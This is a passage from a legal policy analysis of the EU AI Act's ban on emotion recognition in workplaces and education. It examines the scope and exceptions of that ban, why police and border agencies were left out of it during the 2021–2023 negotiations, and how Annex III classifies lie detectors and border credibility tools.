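The ban stops a call centre from analysing its agents' voices to find out which of them are angry. But if it transcribed the calls and ran sentiment analysis on the text, that would probably not count as emotion recognition on the Commission's reading.

Horiuchi's objection to rules based on the source of a score applies here, although the article presents such evasion as a possibility the studies have not tested. The article also calls the gap "functional, not absolute", because other rules may apply. For example, software that evaluates workers' performance can be high-risk under a different entry in Annex III, whatever data it uses. The employer could then keep using the software but would have duties to meet.

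There is still a decent case for limiting the definition to biometric data. Regulators can more easily check whether a product takes in voice recordings or only text than decide whether a score describes someone's mental state. The limit also keeps the law's scope manageable. Without it, a customer service chatbot that apologises when a message sounds angry might be a high-risk system. People also have more control over what they write than over their pulse or what a camera picks up as they walk through a station.

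Horiuchi similarly accepts that brain data has an easily identified source and that collecting it can be invasive and hard to avoid. Horiuchi proposes regulating any technology that attributes a mental state to a particular person, with additional duties where the source of the data makes this more intrusive. The rules would not cover ordinary predictions or the impressions people form of each other without a machine.

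The AI Act's limit to biometric data is reasonable if the concern is mistakes, but much harder to defend if the concern is privacy. The drafters doubted that bodily signals reveal emotions reliably, and El-Tawil and colleagues' results suggest that this doubt may apply less to words. Inferences from text can still be unreliable, however. Horiuchi cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personalities from their Facebook posts, and the estimates correlated with the users' own answers at only 0.29 on average. Better accuracy would not remove the privacy problem, since an employer who correctly detects that a worker is depressed has learned something the worker may have wanted to keep private.

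### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f), which bans inferring emotions in workplaces and education institutions, has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Recital 44* page gives the imbalance of power in those places as one reason for the ban. The ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service for this purpose, and using it, so it applies to both the company that sells the system and the employer that runs it. An employer that builds its own system also breaks the law, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

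The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include offices, warehouses, shops, stadiums, cars, temporary sites and virtual spaces. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and self-employed people as well as employees. Job applicants have the same protection, so a company may not use software to detect nerves in a video interview. The Dutch data protection authority takes a similar view and includes people who work from home, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Commission says the ban covers software that monitors the emotional tone of video meetings, even if the employer's aim is to prevent conflict within the team.

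A call centre may not track its agents' anger through their voices or webcams, but it may track customers' anger, for instance to help agents deal with them. The Commission also allows emotion recognition for an agent's personal training if the results do not reach human resources and cannot affect the agent's assessment or promotion. A court could reject this permission because it has little basis in the article, which makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

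The ban does not protect shoppers, travellers or other members of the public. A supermarket or bank may use cameras to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, provided that it does not track its employees and has sufficient safeguards. The Act generally classes such systems as high-risk. Its bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may also apply to some of them.

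Cameras aimed at the public often film staff too, and the Commission is less strict about this than its supermarket example suggests. It accepts that systems that look for aggression at a football stadium or a central station will sometimes infer the emotions of security staff. It places these systems outside the ban because assessing employees is not their main objective. Operators must still take steps to avoid screening employees and make sure that the system does not harm them.

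"Education institutions" include public and private schools, universities, vocational schools and online courses, for students of any age. The Commission also includes admissions tests. It looks for institutions that can award a certificate, so the ban doesn't cover a language app that someone uses at home. The ban does apply if a school requires its students to use the same app with emotion recognition. It also protects teachers, as workers. In education too, the Commission allows emotion recognition in role-play training, such as for actors or teachers, if the results cannot affect evaluation or certification.

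### The medical and safety exceptions

The European Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. For therapy, an employer or school may use only medical devices with a CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU requirements. General wellbeing, job satisfaction and motivation do not count as medical reasons. The Commission also excludes systems that try to detect burnout or depression at work from the medical exception, although both conditions can need medical care.

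The Commission's positive examples are tools that support autistic employees or students and tools that improve access for blind or deaf people. These examples do not fit the CE condition perfectly. For instance, an app that tells a blind employee when a colleague looks annoyed might be very useful without being a medical device, and the Commission does not explain whether the employee could use it.

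Safety here means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud, so a bank could not use this exception to watch its cashiers for signs of guilt. The exception could cover a worker who handles dangerous machines or chemicals, because high stress or poor concentration could lead to an accident. Even then, the employer must show that no less intrusive method would work, limit the monitoring in time and scale, and have sufficient safeguards. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion on the particular use. The employer may not reuse the data to assess the worker's performance.

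The Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better than it does. The Commission gives the example of a country that forbids emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes, and adds that collective agreements between employers and unions may also offer more protection.

### Does the ban cover intentions?

The definition in Article 3(39) covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. This difference matters for software that tries to predict what workers will do. The Future of Privacy Forum imagines an employer who analyses employees' faces in video calls to detect who intends to resign. A police force might want similar software to find officers who intend to leak documents.

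The Forum reads the ban as not covering intentions. The legislators mentioned intentions in the definition but not in the ban, and courts tend to be careful about extending a prohibition that carries heavy fines. The Forum also says that recital 44 does not mention intentions, but this is overstated. The recital refers to systems that infer "emotions or intentions" when it describes the risk of discrimination, and only its later sentence about what the law should prohibit is limited to people's "emotional state".

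The European Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions as well as emotions, in paragraph 245 of the Prohibition Guidelines. The law firm Freshfields reads the paragraph the same way, and the Forum reports that the Dutch data protection authority also includes intentions. But the Commission's reasoning is thin. It explains why a ban on inferring emotions should also cover identifying them, then adds "or intentions" without a separate explanation. Its stronger argument is that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, which cover intentions.

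The same paragraph limits the ban to biometric data, but Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data either. Read strictly, the ban therefore covers emotions inferred from any data, including workers' emails. Read with the definition in Article 3(39), it is limited to biometric data but also covers intentions. The Forum accepts the biometric limit but doubts that intentions are included, and this combination protects workers least. Of the two consistent readings, the second, which is the Commission's, is more likely to succeed because recital 44 refers to biometric data and intentions in the same sentence.

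In practice the dispute may affect few products. The Commission's examples include software that infers from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent. Such software detects an emotion in order to make its prediction, so the ban would apply under either reading. The difficult case is a system that predicts from eye movements that someone is likely to resign, without estimating any feeling. Only the Court of Justice can settle that case authoritatively, unless the legislators rewrite Article 5. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), changing Article 5 requires new legislation, whereas the Commission can amend the high-risk uses in Annex III itself.

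### Police and border agencies as employers

The ban protects police officers and border guards at work, because Article 5(1)(f) makes no exception for public employers. An agency could be exempt only where the whole Act does not apply, such as when a system is used exclusively for national security.

A police force would probably break the law if it gave its patrol officers wristbands and used AI to report each officer's stress level to a supervisor, even if it meant well and called the scheme a wellbeing programme. A heartbeat is biometric data, and a patrol car is a workplace. The force might argue that stress is a physical state, like fatigue, and so is not an emotion. Recital 18 does not settle this, because it mentions neither stress nor anxiety. But the European Commission does not accept general stress monitoring as a health or safety measure, and it says that employers may not use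 stress levels to measure anxiety.

Fewer restrictions would apply if the wristband reported only a heart rate. Horiuchi draws this line in the proposal for a broader law, which would regulate a heart-rate report once it became a claim about anxiety, attention or mood. A system that warns a border guard who is falling asleep at the wheel is also lawful under Article 5(1)(f), because drowsiness is not an emotion.

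The safety exception might cover armed officers or a bomb disposal team during an operation. A mistake under extreme stress could kill someone, which is at least as serious as the Commission's example of dangerous machinery. But monitoring every officer on every shift would go well beyond that example. The force would also have to show that the software works well enough to be necessary, which could be difficult given El-Tawil and colleagues' poor results for activation. The supervisor could not use the software's results to decide promotions or disciplinary cases.

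The ban also prevents a police force from using emotion recognition on applicants. A police academy that awards a qualification is probably an education institution as well as a workplace. The Commission's examples about personal training and role-play suggest that it would allow an academy to record recruits' stress during a simulated arrest, as long as only the recruits saw the results and the results could not affect a grade or a posting.

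Officers therefore have a protection that the people they question do not. If a border agency uses an emotion recognition camera while a guard interviews a traveller, Article 5(1)(f) prohibits it from assessing the guard's emotions but not the traveller's. Filming both is not automatically illegal, because the Commission tolerates some accidental analysis of staff. But the agency would probably breach the ban if it kept the guard's scores and discussed them at an appraisal.

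The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes. This maximum matters more for vendors than for police forces, which have no turnover. Article 99 of the Act lets each member state decide to what extent its public authorities can be fined, and Article 100 sets a maximum of €1.5 million for EU bodies such as Frontex.

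The Forum dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2025, when the Act's chapter on penalties started to apply, but the European Commission gives 2 August 2026 for the rules on enforcing the prohibitions. Both dates have passed, so the difference matters only for earlier breaches. The AI Omnibus has added prohibitions to Article 5 from 2 December 2026, but the change described in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images and video.

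### Stricter rules for platform workers

Couriers, drivers and others who get their work through an app have further protection. Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, bans digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A footnote in the European Commission's Prohibition Guidelines lists the directive among the laws that still apply when a system qualifies for the medical or safety exception.

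The directive's rule is broader than Article 5(1)(f) because it does not depend on biometric data. A delivery platform that used automated monitoring to estimate a courier's frustration from chat messages would break this rule but, on the Commission's reading, not the AI Act's ban. "Psychological state" may also cover conditions that are not emotions, such as depression or burnout. The rule has no medical or safety exception, so a platform could not justify the processing as accident prevention. It also applies from the start of recruitment and protects self-employed people.

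For these workers, the directive closes much of the gap that Horiuchi describes. It does little for police officers and border guards, because ordinary public employers are not digital labour platforms. A private security guard who gets airport shifts through an app could have this protection, while a border guard at the same airport would have only the AI Act's ban and general data protection law.

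## Why does the ban leave out police and borders?

Police and border agencies may use emotion recognition on the public because member state governments opposed a wider ban in the final negotiations on the AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament had voted to prohibit the technology in law enforcement and border management as well as at work and in education. The December 2023 compromise kept the ban only for work and education. In recital 44, legislators gave two main reasons for the ban: the weak science behind the technology and the unequal power between those who use it and those it is used on. Both reasons apply at least as well to asylum seekers at a border as to employees at work.

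### The drafts from 2021 to 2023

The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 did not ban emotion recognition anywhere. The bans in its proposed Article 5, reproduced in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), covered manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places. The Commission's high-risk list included emotion recognition by name only for police, migration and border authorities. Most other users would only have had to tell people that the system was running. The Commission therefore treated police and border use as riskier than most uses in offices and classrooms, and the final Act reversed that order.

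The EU's data protection authorities objected within two months. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees EU bodies such as Frontex. In a joint opinion of 18 June 2021, they called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and asked for a ban (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). In their press release, they allowed exceptions for "very specified cases", such as some health purposes, and did not mention police or borders among them.

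Campaigners used the opinion to press for a full ban. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, complained in *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* that the proposal did not even class emotion recognition as high-risk. That was true of most uses, but not of the police and border uses on the Commission's high-risk list.

The member states' negotiating position, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), contained no ban on emotion recognition. Their ambassadors endorsed it unanimously on 18 November 2022. The Council deleted three other security uses from the high-risk list (deepfake detection by police, crime analytics and checks on travel documents) but kept police lie detectors and emotion detection on it. It also wanted to give police "flexibility" in using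 high-risk systems, subject to safeguards.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Amendment 226 banned AI systems that infer emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education institutions, with no exception for medical or safety reasons. Parliament did not go as far as the data protection authorities, because its text would have let shops and advertisers keep using the technology under the high-risk rules.

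These drafts also help with the dispute over whether biometric data must be able to identify someone. The Commission's 2021 definition included that condition, and the Council deleted it. Parliament kept the GDPR's definition but added a second term, "biometrics-based data", and classed emotion recognition as a use of either kind of data. Both the Council and Parliament seem to have wanted the law to cover emotion recognition systems even when they could not identify the person. This supports the Commission's current reading of the Act.

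### What the governments wanted

Most of what is known about the governments' reasons comes from leaked minutes. In *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, written for the journalism group Investigate Europe, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) analysed more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' closed meetings. On 29 November 2023, a week before the final talks, Denmark's ambassador said any ban "must be proportionate" and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar position, and the minutes describe all of them as "generally critical" of extending prohibitions to law enforcement.

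Denmark's condition is reasonable, but police use of emotion recognition would probably have qualified for a ban under it. In recital 44, the legislators warn that the technology may lead to discriminatory outcomes, and they do not limit this warning to workplaces. The racial gaps that Khan and Stinson found in face models also suggest a risk of discrimination.

Maggiore and colleagues attribute much of the outcome to France, but the French statements they quote are mostly about other parts of the Act. In November 2022 France insisted on excluding security and defence from the law "at all costs". A year later it warned that companies might move to regions where fundamental rights "did not play a role" if the EU did not permit wider use of the technologies. Greece wanted prisons and border zones excluded from any ban, but the article connects this demand with live biometric analysis. On emotion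 recognition, the quoted evidence points more clearly to Denmark and the three countries that sided with it.

The article is a limited source because it includes only the sentences the journalists chose to quote, and it wrongly states that the ban stops shops from tracking customers' buying intentions. The governments of France, Greece, Portugal and Italy did not respond to the journalists' questions before publication. Still, the minutes fit the text the Council put forward a few days later.

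### The December 2023 compromise

The final talks between Parliament, Council and Commission began on 6 December 2023. One official told Investigate Europe that the negotiators reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning, after spending the night on other matters.

In *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning published the text the Council presented during those talks. The Council now accepted a ban on emotion recognition, but only in "workplace and education institutions" and with an exception for medical or safety reasons. According to press reports cited in the article, Parliament's liberal negotiator, Dragoș Tudorache, supported the Council's demands on prohibitions at least for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, whose party led the Spanish government, which was chairing the Council's side. Brando Benifei, Parliament's Social Democrat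 negotiator, opposed them.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Parliament's announcement, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists emotion recognition "in the workplace and educational institutions" among the banned practices. Comparing the Council's draft with Parliament's summary of the adopted law shows that the final article keeps the draft's scope and exceptions almost word for word.

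Parliament got something in return. The Council had started with no ban, and its December draft prohibited only the use of these systems. The Act also prohibits selling them for use at work or in education. It also puts emotion recognition in general on the high-risk list, which Parliament had asked for and the Council's 2022 text had not included.

Civil society groups were disappointed. In *EU AI Act* (2023), EDRi acknowledged some protections but said the Act fell short of its potential. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch told Henning that member states seemed to have supported "some of the most foolish systems" imaginable.

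Security agencies kept working on the details after the EU adopted the Act. According to a paper from the Council of the European Union (2024), Estonia asked the Commission to clarify the high-risk entry for emotion recognition. Estonia said that Europol, the EU's police agency, had already combined the member states' proposals into one document.

### Do the reasons for the ban stop at the border?

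Most of the passage on the science in Parliament's 2023 explanation of its ban also appears in the final recital 44. Both texts list limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main shortcomings of the technology. Barrett and colleagues used the same three criteria, reliability, specificity and generalisability, in their review.

The drafters made two important changes to the rest. They removed Parliament's sentence saying that unreliable systems carried major risks of abuse, especially in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. They also added an argument that Parliament's recital had not used. The version on the European Commission's page refers to the "imbalance of power in the context of work or education". The drafters may simply have thought this a good argument, but it also gave them a reason for a ban that now covered only workplaces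 and education.

The scientific reason for the ban does not depend on where the technology is used. A scowl is no better evidence of anger in an airport than in an office. It may be worse evidence, because expressions vary between cultures (recital 44) and border guards meet people from more cultures than most managers do. Travellers also have many innocent reasons to be nervous, such as a tight connection or a bad experience with police at home. An asylum seeker may look frightened because of what they fled, and a system that treats fear as suspicious would count this against the people asylum is meant to protect.

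Unequal power is also a stronger reason for a ban at the border than at work. A worker has a contract, often a union, and some chance of finding another job. A traveller who refuses an interview may lose the trip, and an asylum seeker usually cannot go back. The officer can detain people or refuse them entry, which no employer can do. In recital 59 the legislators describe police use of AI as involving "a significant degree of power imbalance" that can lead to arrest or loss of liberty, and in recital 60 they call people in migration procedures particularly vulnerable. They cited these facts as reasons to class such systems as high-risk, but they cited the same kind of imbalance at work as a reason to ban emotion recognition there.

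One real difference is that monitoring at work or school can last far longer than at the border. An employer can monitor a worker for eight hours a day over many years, and a pupil cannot choose to stay away from class, whereas a border interview is over in minutes. This may be a good reason to worry less about tourists, who meet a guard a few times a year, but it does not apply to prisoners or people in immigration detention, whom the authorities can watch all day and who cannot leave.

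### The case for treating security agencies differently

The most obvious argument for the distinction is that police need to discover things that people are hiding. A manager can ask staff whether they are unhappy, but a bomber will not tell police the truth. A missed attack is also far worse than a missed complaint about working conditions, so even a weak signal might be worth having at an airport.

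This argument is unpersuasive because the trials at airports and borders did not establish that the signal improves on what officers already do. The legislators also did not treat security needs as decisive elsewhere in Article 5. They banned building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet, although police would find such databases useful.

Lawmakers could have chosen a middle option between a ban and no ban, as they did for live facial recognition. According to the European Parliament's announcement, police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims or preventing a specific terrorist threat, and only with prior judicial authorisation. The AI Act has no such requirement for emotion recognition. This difference is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy, since a facial match is at least easier to check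 than an inferred emotion. It is also hard to justify by the number of people affected, since a system that scans a station for aggressive faces affects everyone who walks past a camera, just as live facial recognition does.

Defenders, like iBorderCtrl's developers, also stress that a human remains involved in the decision. Employers could say the same about monitoring staff, but Article 5(1)(f) makes no exception for those who promise that a human will make the final decision. The Act's strictest rule on human review, which requires two people to confirm a result separately, covers remote biometric identification, not emotion recognition, and police and border agencies are sometimes exempt from it.

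Another defence is that public authorities have to obey constitutional and human rights law, which mostly does not bind private employers directly. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Investigate Europe that an exception in the Act does not mean a practice is allowed, because many national and constitutional laws protect fundamental rights. He expects the exceptions to have little effect in practice. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel is less reassured. She points out that oversight usually starts after the violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

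Van Brakel's point is particularly serious for migrants, because a traveller who has already been sent home will rarely sue over a score they may never have seen. *Cop out*, a critique of the Act's security exemptions by the civil liberties group Statewatch, adds that the safeguards would operate within institutions that already treat people unequally. It cites a 2018 study of criminal justice systems in 12 member states, which found disparities between ethnic, racial and national groups in at least some stages of the process.

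The last argument for regulating these uses instead of banning them is that regulation can separate good systems from bad ones, while a ban stops both. Developers of high-risk systems have to document their accuracy and test for bias, so regulators could learn which products work and withdraw those that don't. This is a sensible approach to a technology with uncertain benefits, but legislators could have used the same procedure for offices and schools and did not trust it there. If a conformity assessment is enough to protect asylum seekers, it is hard to see why it would not be enough to protect employees and students.

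The arguments for the distinction are better reasons to allow some police uses than to keep the present rule. A serious and specific threat might justify an exception with a judge's approval, as with live facial recognition. The arguments give much weaker support to routine screening of people whom nobody suspects.

### Would better accuracy undermine the ban?

Many supporters of the ban emphasise the scientific case for it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, urged the Dutch data protection authority to interpret the ban broadly and allow few or no exceptions. According to Biometric Update's *EPIC*, the group's reason was that the technology completely lacks scientific support. Critics could reply that the ban should end once the science improves.

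The ban would not legally end by itself if emotion recognition became accurate. Article 5(1)(f) contains no accuracy test, so a company with a 99% accurate system still could not sell it to employers for monitoring staff, and recital 44 cannot override the article. The company could try to persuade the Court of Justice that the ban had become disproportionate, but it would then have to address the other reasons in recital 44, which are intrusion and unequal power.

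Those reasons get stronger as accuracy improves, because a reliable system reveals more of what workers want to keep private. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* treats the risk to workers' rights in an unequal relationship as a separate objection from the weak science. The data protection authorities also did not make their call for a ban conditional on accuracy, though they allowed narrow exceptions such as health.

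For border control, better emotion recognition would solve only part of the scientific problem. Even if a camera detected fear perfectly, the officer would not know whether the traveller was afraid of being caught with drugs, of flying or of the officer. Inferring guilt from fear would require separate evidence.

Campaigners who argue for extending the ban only because emotion recognition is inaccurate would have a much weaker case if a well-designed trial at a real border found that a system caught many more smugglers than random checks. Those who object to the state examining people's feelings at all would have no reason to change their minds. But governments cannot justify using today's systems on travellers by pointing to the accuracy of some future system.

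### How the list can change

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need changing, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. This follows the position of Parliament, which had asked for an annual review that included the prohibitions. In 2022 the Council had wanted to review only the high-risk list, every 24 months.

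A review alone cannot change the ban, however. To extend it, the Commission would have to propose a law amending Article 5, and Parliament and the Council would both have to agree. No change to the emotion recognition ban has followed the Commission's 2026 report under Article 112(1).

The AI Omnibus shows that this can happen quickly. The Commission proposed it to delay the high-risk rules and reduce burdens on companies, according to an announcement reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. But the final law also added two prohibitions to Article 5, both on other uses of AI, and left the emotion recognition ban unchanged.

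The Council would probably be the main obstacle to a wider ban. It normally adopts such laws by qualified majority, so a law can be blocked by 13 of the 27 member states, or by four or more states with over 35% of the EU's population. Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia together have only about 9%. Adding France would bring them to roughly 24%, so they would still need another large country, such as Italy, or many smaller ones.

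A country that wanted a stricter rule might not have to wait for other member states. The Act generally prevents them from restricting AI systems more than it does, with exceptions such as laws that protect workers. But a government can decide not to buy emotion recognition for its own police. It is less certain whether its parliament could also pass a law banning police from using it, and a vendor might challenge such a law as a barrier to the single market.

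## How does the AI Act classify police and border uses?

Article 5 of the AI Act does not ban emotion recognition by police and border agencies, so Annex III determines how the Act treats it. The three most relevant entries all classify systems as high-risk. Point 1(c) covers emotion recognition by almost any user, point 6(b) covers "polygraphs or similar tools" in law enforcement, and point 7(a) covers the same tools in migration, asylum and border control.

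The entries are only a few lines long. The most detailed interpretation of them is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026, "Draft High-Risk Guidelines"). Secure Privacy (2026), a privacy software company, reports that the Commission extended the deadline for the consultation on the draft from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year.

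The Commission does not seem to have adopted final guidelines by early December 2026. *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (European Commission, 2026) does not include them among the topics member states' representatives discussed on 18 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published six days after the meeting, does not report their adoption either. There are therefore no changes to compare yet, and some of the examples below could change within weeks.

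### Emotion or deception?

The European Commission distinguishes the entries by what the software is meant to detect. Emotion recognition infers a state such as sadness or anger, while a polygraph is used to assess whether someone is telling the truth. A traditional polygraph measures heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and skin conductivity. The Commission's "similar tools" include voice stress analysis, pupil measurement, brain imaging and software that analyses micro-expressions, body language or speech.

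The Commission notes that fear may serve as a proxy for lying, so a lie detector may contain emotion recognition and fall under point 1 as well. Under the draft's reasoning, iBorderCtrl's lie detector, Silent Talker, would probably count only as a lie detector, because it turned combinations of facial movements directly into a deception score and never produced a label such as "afraid".

The wording of the definition in Article 3(39) favours putting biometric lie detectors under both the polygraph and emotion recognition entries, though a court could decide either way. The definition covers intentions as well as emotions, and someone who lies to a border guard normally intends to mislead the guard. The Prohibition Guidelines also give lie detectors as an example of emotion recognition in policing. However, if every biometric lie detector were an emotion recognition system, the legislators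 would have had little need to list polygraphs separately.

The classification affects who checks the product. According to the Commission, a border tool that also falls under point 1 needs a third-party conformity assessment, while a tool that falls only under point 6 or 7 needs just the provider's own assessment. This slightly overstates the difference, because Article 43 also lets providers of point 1 systems assess themselves if they have applied harmonised technical standards. The difference still gives vendors a reason to claim that their products detect lies without detecting emotions such as fear.

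The polygraph entries are broader than point 1(c) in one respect, because they do not mention biometric data. The Commission's border example includes software that analyses a traveller's statements as well as their behaviour. Software that judges credibility from a transcript alone looks less like a polygraph, but it could still be high-risk under other entries. Point 6(c) covers tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, and the Commission includes checking whether a witness's statements are consistent. Point 7(c) covers similar tools for asylum, visa and residence applications. Analysing text instead of voices would therefore help a vendor less here than in a call centre.

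### The border interview and the Article 5 bans

In the European Commission's main border example, guards at an airport take a traveller aside for a second inspection. An officer asks the questions, and an AI system analyses the traveller's verbal and non-verbal responses to give the officer a "supplementary credibility indicator". In a similar example, a consulate analyses visa applicants' voices.

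The AI Act's bans need to be checked first, because a prohibited system remains illegal even if it meets the high-risk requirements. The workplace ban protects border guards but doesn't extend to travellers, so five other bans remain to be considered.

Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission discusses only the second ban in its border section. It argues that a tool is not prohibited merely because it misinterprets stress or cultural differences, because the mistake may affect how the officer assesses the evidence but does not necessarily change what the traveller does.

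The same argument applies to manipulation, because the indicator gives information to the officer. It would not apply to an animated interviewer designed to frighten people into confessing. The Commission's argument is less convincing when an asylum seeker who knows that a machine is scoring them leaves out the most painful part of their story to avoid looking nervous. That is a change in behaviour, and it could lead to them being refused protection. But the ban also requires the system to exploit their vulnerability, which would be hard to prove if the system only measured their reactions.

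Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, which involves evaluating people over a period of time. The Commission says that ranking migrants by their physiological reactions, behaviour or online activity to produce a general trustworthiness score may count as social scoring, especially if authorities use the score in other contexts or treat people worse because of it. An indicator from one interview does not meet this test. The risk of breaking the ban would grow if the agency stored the indicators from every trip and used them years later to decide on a residence permit.

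Article 5(1)(d) bans assessing a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Commission accepts that a border tool that infers "criminal intent" from gaze or speech may break this ban. The credibility indicator falls outside it because it concerns the truth of the traveller's answers, not a future crime. However, if a vendor calculated the same score but called it "smuggling risk", and the software had no other evidence about the traveller, the new label could turn a high-risk system into a prohibited one. If the score also took account of verifiable facts linking the traveller to smuggling, the ban would probably not apply, and the tool could fall under point 7(b), which covers assessments of the security, migration or health risk that a person poses.

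Remote biometric identification is the easiest to rule out. It means establishing who someone is, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Here the traveller is answering an officer's questions, and the software assesses their credibility, not their identity. Article 5(1)(h) would not apply at passport control anyway, because it bans only real-time identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. The Commission says an airport's border control area is not such a space, although the common areas generally are.

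### Why the interview tool is high-risk

The indicator is not banned, and it falls under point 7(a) because a border authority uses it to judge truthfulness. If police used the same tool at the same desk for law enforcement, point 6(b) would apply. The officer's role does not affect either classification. The European Commission says that only the intended purpose counts, and that an indicator may significantly influence a human decision because people rely too much on automated results.

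Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. A system needs to meet only one of four conditions, but the Commission interprets them narrowly, and the credibility indicator meets none:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned visa documents into text. Scoring a person's credibility requires a judgement about that person.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity, such as the wording of a finished document. The officer is still conducting the interview.
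- It detects patterns in past decisions, for instance to find officials who have departed from earlier practice. The indicator evaluates the traveller, and it arrives before the decision.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files. The Commission excludes any system that produces a specific evaluation of the case.

In the border example, the Commission reasons that the system's evaluations directly influence an individual examination. A vendor could dispute this by pointing to the word "supplementary" and promising that officers will give the indicator little weight, much as iBorderCtrl's developers did.

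A stronger reason is that Article 6(3) never exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, and the Commission's examples include reliability and behaviour. A credibility indicator evaluates both, however much weight the officer gives it. The Commission uses this argument against lie detectors in police interrogations but, oddly, does not repeat it for the border.

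A vendor also can't avoid the rules by dividing the product into parts. The Commission says software that cleans up interview recordings and extracts facial landmarks (points marking features such as the corners of the mouth) could qualify as preparatory. But landmarks are a common first step in analysing expressions, and if a second module used them to score deception, the Commission would treat the two modules as one high-risk system.

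The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasons and, according to the draft, register the system in an EU database. The market surveillance authority can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

### Body cameras, transcripts and changes in tone

These are some of the draft's examples, with the entry that the European Commission applies to each:

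| What the system does | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gives a border guard a credibility indicator | 7(a) |
| Analyses a suspect's micro-expressions during interrogation to assess credibility | 6(b) |
| Flags "aggressive posture" on a police body camera | 1(c) |
| Transcribes or translates a border interview | Not 7(a) |
| Transcribes a police interview and marks changes in tone | Not 6(b), but possibly 1(c) |
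| Detects a fighting stance on video | Generally not high-risk |

The body camera, which assesses whether someone is likely to start a fight, falls under point 1(c) because the Commission thinks it infers anger. It is not a polygraph, since it does not assess whether anyone is lying.

The Commission does not consider whether the camera breaks the ban on crime prediction, although attacking an officer is a crime and the camera assesses how likely an attack is. The Commission's warning about inferring "criminal intent" at borders suggests that it should have considered this. Police could reply that the officer is already dealing with a confrontation, so the assessment also depends on what the person is visibly doing. This defence is good if the person is shouting and pushing, but poor if the camera's alert is the only sign of trouble.

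A bigger problem is the boundary between the body camera and the last example in the table. The Commission lists software that detects running, raised arms or "a fighting stance" among the police systems that are generally not high-risk. But an aggressive posture and a fighting stance may be the same thing. The Commission explains that the listed software looks for potentially unlawful behaviour and does not identify the person. Emotion recognition doesn't require identification either, as the Commission says in an example about call centres.

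Recital 18 draws a better distinction, between detecting a visible movement and inferring an emotion or intention from it. Software that reports "arms raised" only detects a movement, while software that reports "likely to attack" infers an intention, even if its manual never mentions anger. "Fighting stance" falls between the two because it describes a posture by what the person seems about to do. Unless the final guidelines clarify this, a vendor could sell a system the Commission considers high-risk under a description it considers harmless.

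Interview transcription software that marks changes in tone raises a similar problem. A plain transcript records what the person said, but marking where the voice became higher or the speech slower directs the officer's attention to particular answers. The Commission keeps such software out of point 6(b) as long as it draws no conclusion about truthfulness, but adds that it should be checked to see whether it amounts to emotion recognition. In an interrogation, however, an officer may well treat a marked answer as suspicious. The software would then have much the same effect as a lie detector, but with no stated accuracy rate to test.

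Another example in the draft is monitoring police officers' own fatigue or stress for occupational health and safety. The Commission says this falls outside point 1(c), citing recital 18, and outside the workplace ban, because the purpose is medical or safety-related. These two reasons are inconsistent. If stress is a physical state like fatigue, the ban does not apply, so the force needs no exception. If the force does need the exception, the system recognises emotions, and the Commission says elsewhere in the draft that workplace systems allowed for medical or safety reasons are high-risk. The example is also more lenient than the Prohibition Guidelines, in which the Commission did not accept general stress monitoring as a safety measure.

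### Why high-risk does not mean lawful

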